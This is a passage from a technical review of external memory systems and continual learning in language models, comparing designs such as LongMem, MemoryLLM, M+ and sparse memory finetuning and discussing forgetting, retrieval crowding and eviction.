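The first term keeps the copy close to the original weights $W$, and $c$ sets how strongly. The second term favors weights that give the retrieved texts $x_k$ their correct labels $y_k$. In what the paper calls local adaptation, the system took 30 gradient steps towards this minimum, classified the one text, and threw the copy away.

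The model without a memory ended with an average accuracy of 18% over four orderings of the datasets, while a model trained on all five datasets together reached 73.6%. Replay alone gave between 45% and 67%, depending on the order. Local adaptation alone gave 68.8%, and the two together gave 70.6%. When news came first, the model without a memory classified none of the news articles correctly after training on the other four datasets. With the memory, it classified 91.8% correctly, close to the 93.8% of a model trained only on news.

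On a stream of four question-answering datasets, the model forgot less, and the memory helped less. The memory raised the score, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 53.1 to 62.0, compared with 67.8 for joint training.

The retrieved examples had to be relevant, since accuracy on the classification stream fell to 58.2% when random examples replaced similar ones. The system also depended on keeping the key network frozen. In preliminary tests of an earlier version that trained the key network along with everything else, retrieval was only slightly better than picking examples at random. This is more direct evidence that staleness does harm than Wu and colleagues had, since they only suspected it.

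The memory doesn't need to hold every example. Accuracy on the classification stream was still 67.6% when it held a random tenth of them. But storing an example doesn't guarantee that the system will find it. For a question about the name of Bohemond's nephew, the 1,000 nearest entries did not include "who was the nephew of leopold", a relevant example that was in memory but phrased differently. This is functional forgetting, in which an entry stays in memory but the search no longer retrieves it when it would help.

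Much of the learning still happens in the weights. The base model trains on every new example, and each test question needs its own short training run. About 15 steps per question would have been enough, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that the predictions can run in parallel. But for a model with hundreds of billions of weights and many users, making a temporary copy for each question would take a lot of memory and compute. Their result also doesn't show what the same memory could do for a model whose weights never change.

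### One network writes, another reads

Freezing the key network kept the entries in that memory valid. LongMem, introduced in *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), applies the same idea to the keys and values of attention. It divides the Memorizing Transformer's work between two networks. A frozen 24-layer language model, the backbone, reads the text, and the system saves the keys and values from its 18th layer. A trainable 12-layer network, the SideNet, searches the memory and produces the final prediction. The SideNet starts as a copy of every second layer of the backbone and receives the backbone's hidden states, so it doesn't have to learn language from scratch.

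A Memorizing Transformer's stored keys go stale because training changes the weights that compute them. LongMem freezes the backbone, which computes the keys, and trains only the SideNet, which computes the queries. An entry stored 500 steps ago is therefore identical to the one the backbone would compute from the same text today. Freezing the backbone also preserves what it has already learned.

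LongMem's memory holds 65,536 tokens. It groups neighbouring tokens into chunks of four and averages their keys to speed up the search. It then retrieves the 16 best-matching chunks (64 tokens) and mixes the result with local attention through a learned gate, as Wu and colleagues did.

The team compared LongMem with its own version of a Memorizing Transformer, built on the same backbone and trained on the same amount of text. In one test, the models had to pick the real opening of a book's next chapter from among decoys taken from the same book. Given 8,000 tokens of the story so far, the backbone alone was right 18.4% of the time, the Memorizing Transformer 28.7% and LongMem 40.5%.

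Another test put 2,000 labelled examples of a task in memory and 20 in the prompt. Across five tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the backbone averaged 58.7% with the prompt alone. With the stored examples as well, the Memorizing Transformer did no better, at 58.6%, but LongMem reached 66.7%. So once its SideNet had learned to read the memory, LongMem could improve at a task using examples stored there, without training on that task.

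It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from removing staleness, because LongMem also had more weights (558 million versus the Memorizing Transformer's 407 million) and its SideNet gave it 12 more layers to process what it retrieved. A fairer test would have given the Memorizing Transformer a similar number of extra weights.

LongMem's memory also lasts no longer than that of Memorizing Transformers, because it discards the oldest entries when full. Wang and colleagues found that a larger memory was not always better. On books of up to about 50,000 tokens, they got the best perplexity with a memory that held 16,000 tokens rather than 65,000.

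### Pools that overwrite themselves

A memory of fixed size has to lose something, and MemoryLLM loses entries at random rather than oldest first. In *MEMORYLLM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-2-7B a pool of 7,680 vectors called memory tokens. The pools together hold about a billion numbers, and each layer attends to its whole pool whenever the model generates text. The paper describes the pools as parameters that update themselves, but they count as external memory here because, during use, the model writes to them just by reading, without gradients, and its weights stay frozen.

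To store a passage, each layer processes it together with the 256 newest memory tokens. The last 256 output vectors become new memory tokens, and 256 randomly chosen old ones disappear. The expected share of a passage that survives $t$ further updates is therefore

$$\Big(1-\frac{256}{7680}\Big)^t=\Big(\frac{29}{30}\Big)^t$$

About 71% is left after 10 updates, half after 20 and 3% after 100. The team had also tried blending old and new vectors instead of dropping any, but this often damaged both so badly that the model could not fully recover even the latest passage.

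To measure retention, Wang, Gao and colleagues stored a passage, then other passages, and then asked a question about the first. After 20 updates the model still did better than it would have without the passage, but its advantage had shrunk faster than the formula predicts. The team thinks this is because half of a passage often isn't enough to produce the exact answer. They also ran 650,000 updates in a row and found no decline in the model's ability to answer questions about the latest passage. This is good evidence that constant overwriting doesn't break the model, but it doesn't show how long a memory lasts, because by the end nothing of the early passages remained.

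The single-fact tests in *MEMORYLLM* show that new memory entries can interfere with unrelated answers even when the weights are frozen. On a set of deliberately false facts, the model repeated the new fact 98.5% of the time after storing it, but its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 82% to 57%. Freezing the weights still prevented most of the damage, since ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on unrelated facts below 4%. On a second, easier dataset, MemoryLLM showed no such drop.

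A year later, part of the same team published *M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025), which moves the displaced vectors to the computer's main memory instead of discarding them. It can store 150,000 per layer there. When a question arrives, a small trained retriever picks 2,560 of these vectors in each layer and adds them to the 10,240 still in the pool. M+ could answer questions about a passage after reading more than 160,000 tokens of other text, while MemoryLLM failed beyond about 20,000.

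Part of that gain came from changes other than the long-term store. M+ also uses a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and was trained on longer documents. A version with both changes but no long-term store kept its answers for up to about 50,000 tokens on one of the two datasets. The retention tests used only 100 questions per dataset.

After the model had read 160,000 tokens, the retriever found about 30% of the vectors that encoded the relevant passage and left the rest unused. A random choice would have found 3%. The retriever also retained more than a search with attention's own keys, the method used in a Memorizing Transformer. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) uses the M+ store but keeps each document's vectors together and retrieves them as a group, which should avoid retrieving only fragments.

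Compression lowers performance on shorter texts too. On six question-answering tasks with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, M+ averaged 32.8, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.8 when processing the same text directly.

When the memory is full, *MemDefrag* (2026) drops vectors by a rule instead of overwriting them at random. It spreads the losses proportionally across the stored passages, and within each passage it first drops the vectors with the lowest self-information, meaning the most predictable ones. On questions about a passage stored 50 steps earlier, it answered 43.0% correctly, against 17.4% for MemoryLLM and 17.6% for M+. M+ scored almost the same as MemoryLLM here, although the M+ paper had found a wide gap between them. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful about the size of MemDefrag's lead.

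*Memorilla* (October 2026) gives a frozen language model access to a much larger collection. A separate trained module condenses the material relevant to a question into a fixed number of vectors, and new documents can be added without changing the language model. On average, it did better than text retrieval, compression and agent-memory systems while giving the model 20 to 4,212 times fewer document tokens. Its discussion section still proposes adding text retrieval to recover exact names, which the Memorizing Transformer's uncompressed lookups had been best at retrieving.

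### When the base model changes

Everything so far assumes that the model stays the same, but developers often replace their models. This is the most extreme case of staleness, because a different model computes different vectors for the same text. Its queries may have no relation to the stored keys, and the vectors may not even have the same length. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that stored activations are tied to one model's layers and internal representations, and are hard to move to another model.

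| Design | What it writes | What it trains | How it grows | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | A context vector and the next token, for every position | Nothing | One entry per token, without limit | The new model must reread all the text |
| Episodic memory with replay | The text and label of each example, with a key | The whole model on every new example, plus a temporary copy for each question | One entry per example, or per tenth example with a small loss | The memory stays valid, but the new model must learn the tasks |
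| LongMem | Keys and values from one layer | A side network, before use | Up to 65,536 tokens, then drops the oldest | The memory and the side network both need replacing |
| MemoryLLM | 256 compressed vectors per layer for each passage | The model, before use | Fixed size, with random overwriting | The model must learn to write and read again, then reread the text |
| M+ | The same, and it keeps displaced vectors | The model and a retriever, before use | Up to 150,000 displaced vectors per layer, then drops the oldest | As for MemoryLLM, with a new retriever as well |

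kNN-LM is the easiest of the vector memories to rebuild, because one pass over the text produces a new datastore for a fraction of the cost of training on it once. That works only if the developer has kept the text. In that case the text is the part of the memory that lasts, and the keys are an index that each new model has to compute for itself. If the text is gone, the old vectors are of little use to the new model.

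Replacing the base model in LongMem or MemoryLLM also means replacing the trained parts that read the memory. When M+ moved MemoryLLM from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, training had to start again, and the first of three stages alone took four weeks on eight GPUs. Wang, Krotov and colleagues, who developed M+, list being able to replace the base model easily as an advantage of memories that store text.

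The episodic memory of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues avoids most of this problem because its values are text and its keys come from a separate network. A developer could replace the main model and keep every entry, as long as the key network stayed the same. The new model would still have to learn the tasks, but it could train on the examples in the memory. But the search would keep using the old key network as better ones appeared, and switching to one of those would mean recomputing all the keys.

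A memory decoder takes in ordinary text and outputs probabilities for the next token, so it should be portable to any model with the same tokenizer and vocabulary, but not to one that tokenizes text differently. Memorilla leaves sharing one store across language models of different sizes for future work.

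## Does adding to an external memory avoid forgetting, and what can it not teach?

In *DYNA*, Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026) claim that their system is inherently protected from catastrophic forgetting because its language model, a frozen Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, cannot change after its initial training. DYNA stores events as nodes in a graph and links them according to when they happened. To answer a question, it finds matching events, follows links to neighbouring ones, and adds the best-scoring events to the model's prompt.

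### What freezing the weights guarantees

The claim holds for the model itself. A model with an external memory computes its predictions from the input $x$, the weights $W$ and the memory $M$:

$$\text{prediction}=f(x;\,W,\,M)$$

If $W$ is fixed and a developer switches the memory off, the model makes exactly the predictions it made before the memory had any entries, no matter how many have been added since. The developer can also delete a bad entry or restore an earlier copy of the memory without changing anything the model learned in training.

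Freezing the weights protects only what the model knew when its developers froze them. Whatever it has learned since is in the memory, which freezing does not protect. Freezing also doesn't guarantee that answers to old questions stay the same while the memory is on, because new entries can change them, as the false facts stored in MemoryLLM did.

Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan report that DYNA reduced catastrophic forgetting by about 7% relative to fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with full protection. If that is a relative reduction, most of the forgetting remained, and something other than the weights must have caused it. The figure is consistent with full protection only if fine-tuning caused about 7 points of forgetting and DYNA removed all of it.

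To keep the graph from growing without limit, DYNA also deletes events that are older than a set age or have few links to others. If a user mentions an allergy once, in a conversation about only that, either rule could eventually delete the entry, and the frozen model would have no other record of it.

### Separate entries and summed entries

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that human memory is limited mainly by retrieval. A person may still have the information but can't always find it. They also review a related result about neural networks, that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as a key-value memory in which each training input is a key and the correction it caused is a value. In this form, the layer keeps something from every training example.

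The network with two weights, $w$ and $v$, shows what this means. Its input was (1, 0) on task A and (1, 1) on task B. Training on A added 1 × (1, 0) to the weights, and training on B added −1 × (1, 1), which left $w=0$ and $v=-1$. When an input from task A arrives, the layer compares it with both keys and adds up the results:

$$\underbrace{1\times 1}_{\text{entry from A}}+\underbrace{1\times(-1)}_{\text{entry from B}}=0$$

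A's contribution is still in the sum, but B's cancels it. An external table stores the two entries separately. With the keys rescaled to the same length, the query from task A scores 1 against A's key and 0.71 against B's, so a search for the best match returns A's entry intact.

Gershman and colleagues claim that such layers never forget and only lose access, perhaps temporarily. That is true of the mathematical form that lists every past input, but the trained network stores only the total. Many different histories could have produced $w=0$ and $v=-1$, so nobody could recover A's entry from the weights alone. An external table does preserve the entry, which is its real advantage, but the model still has to find it.

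### Eviction and crowding

A memory of fixed size eventually has to drop something, however cleverly it stores its contents. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the minimum size for a simple case. Suppose a model must remember $n$ unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and get no more than a share $\delta$ of them wrong. It then needs at least

$$n\,\big[1+\delta\log_2\delta+(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)\big]\ \text{bits}$$

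Storing a million facts with an error rate of 10% takes about 531,000 bits, and the number of bits doubles when the number of facts doubles. Facts that follow from a common rule need less space, because the memory can store the rule instead.

Developers can avoid eviction by letting the memory grow, but a growing memory makes each entry harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a question has one right entry and each irrelevant entry has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring higher than it. The lookup returns the 32 highest-scoring entries, as in a Memorizing Transformer.

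| Entries in memory | Irrelevant entries expected to outrank the right one | Chance that the right entry is in the top 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | almost 100% |
| 2 million | 20 | about 99% |
| 3.2 million | 32 | about 48% |
| 10 million | 100 | almost 0% |

The right entry can become harder to retrieve as the system stores more entries that compete with it, even though the entry itself is unchanged and the search is no worse at comparing any two entries. This is functional forgetting, and it can happen without changing the weights or deleting anything.

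In a real memory the decline would be more gradual, because some questions have far more close competitors than others. The calculation also assumes that only one entry is useful. Khandelwal and colleagues' datastore had about 3 billion entries and still improved predictions, probably because any stored context followed by the right word could help. Crowding is a greater danger for a fact that appears only once, such as a customer's delivery instructions.

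One remedy is to read more entries for each question. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* tests this on LoCoMo, a benchmark of 10 long conversations and 1,540 questions, with a system that stores and searches the raw text of each conversation. Raising the amount read per question from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.89 points when the store held an eighth of the text and by 3.82 points when it held all of it. On 100 samples from another benchmark, LongMemEval, reading more raised accuracy from 35% to 44% with the full history in store. A bigger memory therefore helps more if the model also reads more of it, but the extra reading uses some of the computation that selective retrieval was meant to save.

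### Outdated entries and lossy summaries

Some entries do harm because the search finds them too easily. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep information between tasks, describes a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because it matches the query more strongly. The system cannot tell an outdated entry from a current one unless it records when entries stop being valid.

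Deleting the old entry whenever a new one contradicts it solves only the easy cases. A note that a user takes the 8:10 train to work becomes outdated when the user starts working from home, but the old and new notes share hardly any words, so the conflict can be hard to detect. Overwriting can also destroy information that was correct at the time and may matter later, such as a former address. Even with the right evidence in its context, a model can still answer wrongly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites tests in which models could say that a fact had changed but did not apply the change in their final answer.

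Summaries keep a memory small, but the system has to choose what to leave out before it receives the questions. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, yet still score well on tests of overall recall. In one small experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a model answered 180 questions about nine conversations. It scored 4.63 out of 100 when it read the whole memory, about 730 tokens, and 3.91 when it read search results from the memory condensed to about 44 tokens. The difference is statistically reliable, but every method scored below 5, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a competent system would lose.

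Repeatedly rewriting the same memory is riskier, since each version builds on the mistakes of the last. In experiments cited in the same paper, repeated rewriting by a language model made memories more useful at first and less useful later. Keeping the raw records remained competitive. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, reports that letting a memory grow without restriction lowers performance because errors spread through it.

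The developer has to balance these losses. A system that saves everything learns quickly but fills up with duplicates and contradictions, while one that saves little is easier to search but lacks information it will need later. Ding and colleagues describe this as the tension between stability and plasticity reappearing outside the weights.

### Four gates between storing and learning

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path from a stored record to better behaviour into four gates:

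1. **Preservation:** the record is still in memory.
2. **Access:** the search brings it into the model's context.
3. **Utilization:** the model takes it into account.
4. **Effect:** the model does better because of it.

The paper proposes that the least reliable gate limits how much a system retains, so improving another gate may achieve little. Suppose the four gates succeed 99%, 60%, 90% and 95% of the time, each given that the previous ones succeeded. A record then helps about 51% of the time. Raising preservation from 99% to 100% would increase this only to 51.3%, while raising access from 60% to 90% would increase it to 76%. Enlarging a memory can even be counterproductive, because it improves preservation but adds competing records that make access worse.

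Many memory benchmarks test a system with questions about a long history it has been given, which mostly measures access to that history. To test whether a system has learned something and kept it, the paper recommends comparing it with an identical system whose memory has been reset. If the system with memory scores 70 and the reset one scores 50, the gain is 20 points. If the scores are 60 and 50 after another thousand entries, the system has kept half of its gain. Measuring the gain both times shows whether a system forgot what it had learned or never learned it.

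The paper applies this comparison to Mem0, a program that uses a language model to extract facts from conversations and store them. After 64 training dialogues from IdeaBench, a test of generating research ideas, Mem0 scored 7.1 points higher on 50 fixed questions than it did with its memory reset. It scored 10.4 points lower after 128 dialogues and 13.9 points lower after 256. Its memory held fewer than 4,000 tokens at the end, under half the limit, so running out of space didn't cause the decline. Periodic consolidation roughly halved the memory, but the final scores were still worse than with no memory.

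These numbers come from one memory program on one benchmark, and the same 30-billion-parameter model wrote the memories, answered the questions and graded the answers. Mem0 also kept writing to its memory during the test. When the paper pools these runs with a second set, the early gain shrinks to 3.2 points and the final loss to 11.6. The memory helps early and hurts later in both analyses, which is good evidence that this system failed at a later gate than preservation, but doesn't show that every memory declines this way.

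### How far a larger memory helps

The same paper proposes a formula for how the benefit of an external memory grows with the resources behind it:

$$\text{excess error}\approx\max_j\; a_j\,x_j^{-\alpha_j}$$

The $x_j$ are four quantities: the amount of experience, the memory's capacity, the amount read from it per question, and the work of writing to and maintaining it. Excess error is the error that more of these resources could remove. The constants $a_j$ and $\alpha_j$ depend on the task and have to be measured. Because the formula takes the largest term, the scarcest resource determines the excess error. Adding capacity, for example, stops helping once reading becomes the bottleneck.

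The paper derives the term for capacity in a simple case. If a few facts answer most questions and demand for the $i$-th most popular fact falls as $i^{-s}$, a memory that keeps the $K$ most popular facts misses a share of questions proportional to $K^{-(s-1)}$. With $s=1.5$, the memory must be four times larger to halve the misses, because each of the added facts is rarely needed.

For knowledge in the weights, the formula has an additional term for interference. This term depends on how much information the weights must hold relative to their capacity, which the paper estimates at roughly 2 bits per parameter. On that estimate, 100 million bits of new information would fill about 50 million parameters. Interference stays close to zero up to a critical load and then rises, as new knowledge overwrites old. The paper includes no such term for external memory, because surviving records stay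 intact when new ones are added.

Most of the paper's curves illustrating this theory are synthetic, including those for error falling as capacity and reading grow together, performance declining as new tasks outgrow a fixed memory, costs at different rates of reuse, and interference. The interference curves show a separate memory module withstanding a hundred times the load of direct weight edits because the paper chose critical loads of 300 and 3. The LoCoMo, LongMemEval and IdeaBench results are measured, but those experiments vary only a few of the resources and do not establish the formula.

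Mem0's decline is consistent with a formula in which more experience never does harm, because the formula describes the best result that any memory system of a given kind could achieve with those resources. The best system could ignore its bad entries. But this also makes the formula hard to refute. The IdeaBench curve is more informative than the theory for a developer who wants to know what happens to an actual system as its memory grows.

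### External memory compared with weight updates

Writing new facts into a model's weights one at a time has tended to damage the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* collects results on model editing, which changes selected weights to insert a fact. With the ROME method, performance declined after roughly 100 to 1,000 successive edits. With MEMIT, a 6-billion-parameter model began to forget catastrophically after about 1,400 successive edits, although the same method could insert 10,000 facts in a single batch. The batch result suggests that the weights had room for the facts and that much of the damage came from making separate changes in sequence. This is a problem for a deployed model, which would receive its facts in sequence.

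*If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison over long interactions. Its benchmark, LifeState-Bench, has a model follow a story through successive episodes and then answer factual questions about the character's own identity, past events and relationships with other characters, which can change as the story goes on. One set of episodes comes from *Hamlet*. The other comes from synthetic scripts, which matter because any large language model was probably trained on *Hamlet* or a great deal of writing about it.

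Fan and colleagues tested models including Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek R1. Methods that kept the history outside the weights did significantly better than methods that wrote it into them, but all models had more trouble with forgetting as interactions grew longer. The team calls this catastrophic forgetting, though where the weights did not change, it would be functional forgetting. The benchmark therefore supports using external memory over writing the history into the weights, but counts against the claim that external memory prevents forgetting.

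External memory isn't the best method for every kind of question. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents ImprintBench, which draws on news events, changes to programming libraries and users' evolving personal histories. It tests simple recall, but also whether a system can replace an outdated belief, combine a new fact with what it already knows, bring up a fact that the question only hints at, and recognize what it doesn't know. Retrieval-based and training-based methods both failed in systematic ways. They shared many of these failures, so moving the knowledge into the weights would not be enough to fix those.

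How often a system updates its weights could also affect whether weight-based memory beats retrieval in a comparison. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) uses the same base model to compare retrieval with a small set of fast weights that accumulate changes during an episode. The fast weights worked best when updated every 4,000 tokens of conversation on LoCoMo and every 12,000 on LongMemEval. Updating more or less often lowered the score on both.

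### What a search cannot bring together

Even a perfectly maintained memory has trouble with questions that depend on many entries. If a search finds each relevant entry independently 90% of the time, it finds all five entries that an answer needs 59% of the time, and all twenty only 12%. A question such as "How many of last year's complaints were about delivery?" may depend on hundreds of entries, but a top-32 lookup returns at most 32, however well it ranks them.

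Geometry also limits which entries a text store can return together. Text stores usually represent each entry with a single vector, called an embedding, and return the entries whose vectors are closest to the question's. If the vectors of four notes are points around a circle, in the order A, B, C, D, the two notes closest to any point on the circle are always neighbours. A search for the best two can therefore return A with B, or B with C, but never A with C. On a sphere, all six pairs of four notes are possible, but with 100 notes at most 294 of the 4,950 pairs can be the top two. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allows far more combinations, but still not all of them if the collection is large enough. Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved a general version of this limit in "On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval" (2025).

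Developers can reduce the problem by returning more results, adding a keyword search, or letting the model search several times. Repeated searches help especially when the model needs one fact to look for another. Suppose the memory records that Ana manages Ben and that Ben manages Carla, and someone asks who manages Carla's manager. The model must first search for "Carla" to find the second fact, which gives it the name "Ben" to search for next.

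kNN-LM can't take this second step, because its datastore only favours words that followed similar text. After "The manager of Carla's manager is", the nearest contexts will be sentences about managers, and nothing makes "Ana" a likely next word among them. In "Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning" (2024), Geng, Zhao and Rush found this weakness across a range of tasks. kNN-LMs did well where recalling a pattern was enough, but struggled where they had to combine several pieces of information to reach a new conclusion. They still gave wrong answers when the experimenters made the retrieval perfect. Better search would therefore not have solved the problem, because the datastore adds to the model's final prediction and takes no part in the reasoning before it.

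This finding applies only partly to other designs. In a Memorizing Transformer, the layers above the memory can combine the retrieved entries with other information. With a text store, the whole model can do this. But in both cases, how well the model combines the entries depends on abilities the frozen weights already have.

A fact can also be relevant without resembling the question. Someone who asks for a satay recipe may have mentioned a peanut allergy months earlier. A person who knows about the allergy would think of it immediately, but a search for text about satay may not find it. ImprintBench tests for this implicit relevance because a system that can only answer direct questions about a fact hasn't fully learned it.

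### Skills that fit in notes and skills that do not

An external memory can store some skills. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists workflows, strategies, rules for using tools, and working programs among the things the memory holds. A frozen model that reads the steps for filing an expense claim can file one, even if its training never covered that company's system. LongMem also got better at classification tasks just by looking up stored examples.

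In all these cases, the model could already carry out each step. The notes specify which of its abilities to use and in what order. Some skills don't break down into steps like that. A strong Go player can write down useful principles, but a beginner who reads them before every move will not play as well, because much of the strong player's skill lies in judging positions at a glance. Stored games would help only when a similar position came up again.

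Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that open-ended learning requires changes to the weights. The argument is strongest for knowledge that builds on itself over a long time. A person who spends years in a new field acquires concepts that make the next ideas easier to think of and change how they see new problems. A frozen model can write down its discoveries, but it has to interpret those notes with the concepts it had when its weights were frozen. As the notes accumulate, it must also find and reread the relevant ones each time. If the ideas require a way of representing problems that the model lacks, longer notes may not supply it.

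HunterJay's "Prosaic Continual Learning" argues the opposite, that text-based memory is enough for most of what people learn on the job. Much of what a new employee learns would fit in a handbook: who is responsible for what, how the team names its files, which customers need special treatment, and which mistakes to avoid. The employee already has general abilities and mostly needs local knowledge. A broadly trained language model is in a similar position, and it can read a handbook in seconds.

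Both positions can be right, since one concerns the learning that most jobs require and the other concerns learning without a fixed limit. They conflict over the cases in between, such as a programmer who spends two years with a large codebase and develops a sense of where bugs are likely to be. The existing experiments don't settle these cases because they didn't test for an ability that notes couldn't convey. Fan and colleagues tested memory for a story, which favors external storage because the answers are facts someone could write down. Mem0's decline shows that a poorly managed memory can do harm, but a better-managed one might have continued to improve.

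Developers may train a procedure into the weights to save money, even where notes would do. If a procedure takes 2,000 tokens to explain, a model that uses it a million times reads two billion tokens of explanation. If training the procedure into the weights costs as much as reading 10 million tokens, the training pays for itself after 5,000 uses, provided the procedure stays the same. A procedure that changes every month is better kept as text, because a note is easy to edit and a developer can check the result.

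*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends putting new experience into an external store first and moving only patterns that have proved reliable many times into the weights, a process called consolidation. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes such a system, HaMo, which updates a memory of strategies quickly and trains the model less often on selected records, with replay of older ones. The paper notes that earlier memory and training methods had not directly settled which experience should stay in the store and which should change the weights. Consolidation brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting, which freezing the model had removed. Sparse memory finetuning is meant to keep that risk small by training only a few entries of a memory layer at a time.

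## Can the memory itself be trained without causing forgetting?

Sparse memory finetuning lies between the two approaches compared so far, because it stores new knowledge in the weights but keeps most of the model fixed. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues proposed it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) because they attribute forgetting to all tasks sharing the same trainable weights.

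### What feed-forward layers store

Ordinary feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, already work much like a table of keys and values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's output for an input vector $x$ as

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i \max(0,\;x\cdot k_i)\;v_i$$

where each key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first weight matrix and each value $v_i$ is a row of its second. Unlike attention, the layer has no softmax, so its keys don't compete with each other and many can be active at once.

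To find out what the keys respond to, the team randomly sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students then read the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to subjects, such as television shows.

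The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next token, then compared the top prediction with the token that followed the example that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance, but few values store a recognizable answer on their own.

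A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it, so the prediction came from combining values. This helps explain why ordinary training causes forgetting. A training step on one new fact changes hundreds of values that many other inputs also depend on.

### A million slots and a cheap search

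A memory layer has far more keys than a feed-forward layer and uses far fewer of them at a time. The lookup works as in a Memorizing Transformer, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training. The layer also scales its output with a gate that, unlike a Memorizing Transformer's, depends on the current token.

Lin and colleagues pretrained a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, in which a memory layer replaces the middle feed-forward layer. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. Four heads search it separately, and each reads 32 slots per token. For each token, one head therefore uses about 33,000 of the roughly one billion numbers stored as values, while the original feed-forward layer used all 50 million of its weights.

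Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow. Memory layers avoid this with product keys, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019. The layer stores two tables of 1,000 half-length keys, $a_1,\dots,a_{1000}$ and $b_1,\dots,b_{1000}$. Joining any $a_i$ to any $b_j$ gives the key of one slot, so the tables define 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million slots. The layer also splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the score of a slot is then a sum of two parts:

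$$q\cdot k_{ij}=q_1\cdot a_i+q_2\cdot b_j$$

The layer needs only 2,000 half-length comparisons to compute all the partial scores. It takes the best 32 from each table, adds each pair across the two tables to get 32 × 32 = 1,024 sums, and keeps the best 32.

This shortcut finds exactly the slots that a full search would find, unlike the Memorizing Transformer's approximate search. If the first half of a slot's key is not among the best 32 in its table, then 32 other slots with the same second half score higher, so the slot cannot be in the top 32. However, product keys restrict where the keys can lie, because 1,000 slots share each half.

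### Choosing which slots to train

Each token reads few slots, so training only the slots that a batch reads might seem enough to prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that it isn't. Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and almost any text reads them. Their method therefore looks for slots that are specific to the new material:

1. It counts how often the batch reads each slot.
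2. It gives each slot a TF-IDF score, a measure that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document.
3. It updates the values of the $t$ slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else unchanged.

The score of slot $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\ln\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads slot $i$, and $n(i)$ is the number of the $N$ background batches that read it at least once. The background was 1,000 random batches of ordinary pretraining text.

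Suppose a batch makes 2,000 reads. One slot accounts for 40 of them, but it also appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches. Another slot accounts for only 20 reads and appears in 4 background batches. Their scores are

$$\frac{40}{2000}\ln\frac{1001}{901}\approx 0.002\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20}{2000}\ln\frac{1001}{5}\approx 0.053$$

The second slot scores about 25 times higher, so the method trains it and leaves the first unchanged. Ranking by raw counts would have selected the first slot instead, and training it might have damaged whatever it does for most other text.

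Every slot that the batch reads still contributes to the model's prediction, but the gradient updates only the chosen slots. The keys and the weights that compute the queries stay frozen, so a sentence reaches the same slots before and after training. This avoids the staleness that affected the Memorizing Transformer's stored keys.

To answer a question about a new fact, the model must still retrieve the slots that training changed. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model used for both the question and every training paraphrase of the fact, and typically found 100 to 500. The model often needed far fewer. Training 25 slots was enough for it to name the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, though a question about a golfer took 100. A fact is spread over many slots that also hold parts of other facts, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a single entry.

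### How much less the model forgot

In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA one at a time. Each batch held 64 paraphrases of one fact, and sparse memory finetuning trained 500 of the million memory slots per batch. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. They scored its answers with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods.

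These falls are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model scored 0.14 when trained with steps too small to change anything, so an 89% fall is a loss of about 0.12.

The memory model also had roughly a billion more weights than the ordinary model used for the other two methods. But extra capacity alone doesn't explain the result, because fully finetuning the memory model caused much worse forgetting than sparsely finetuning it.

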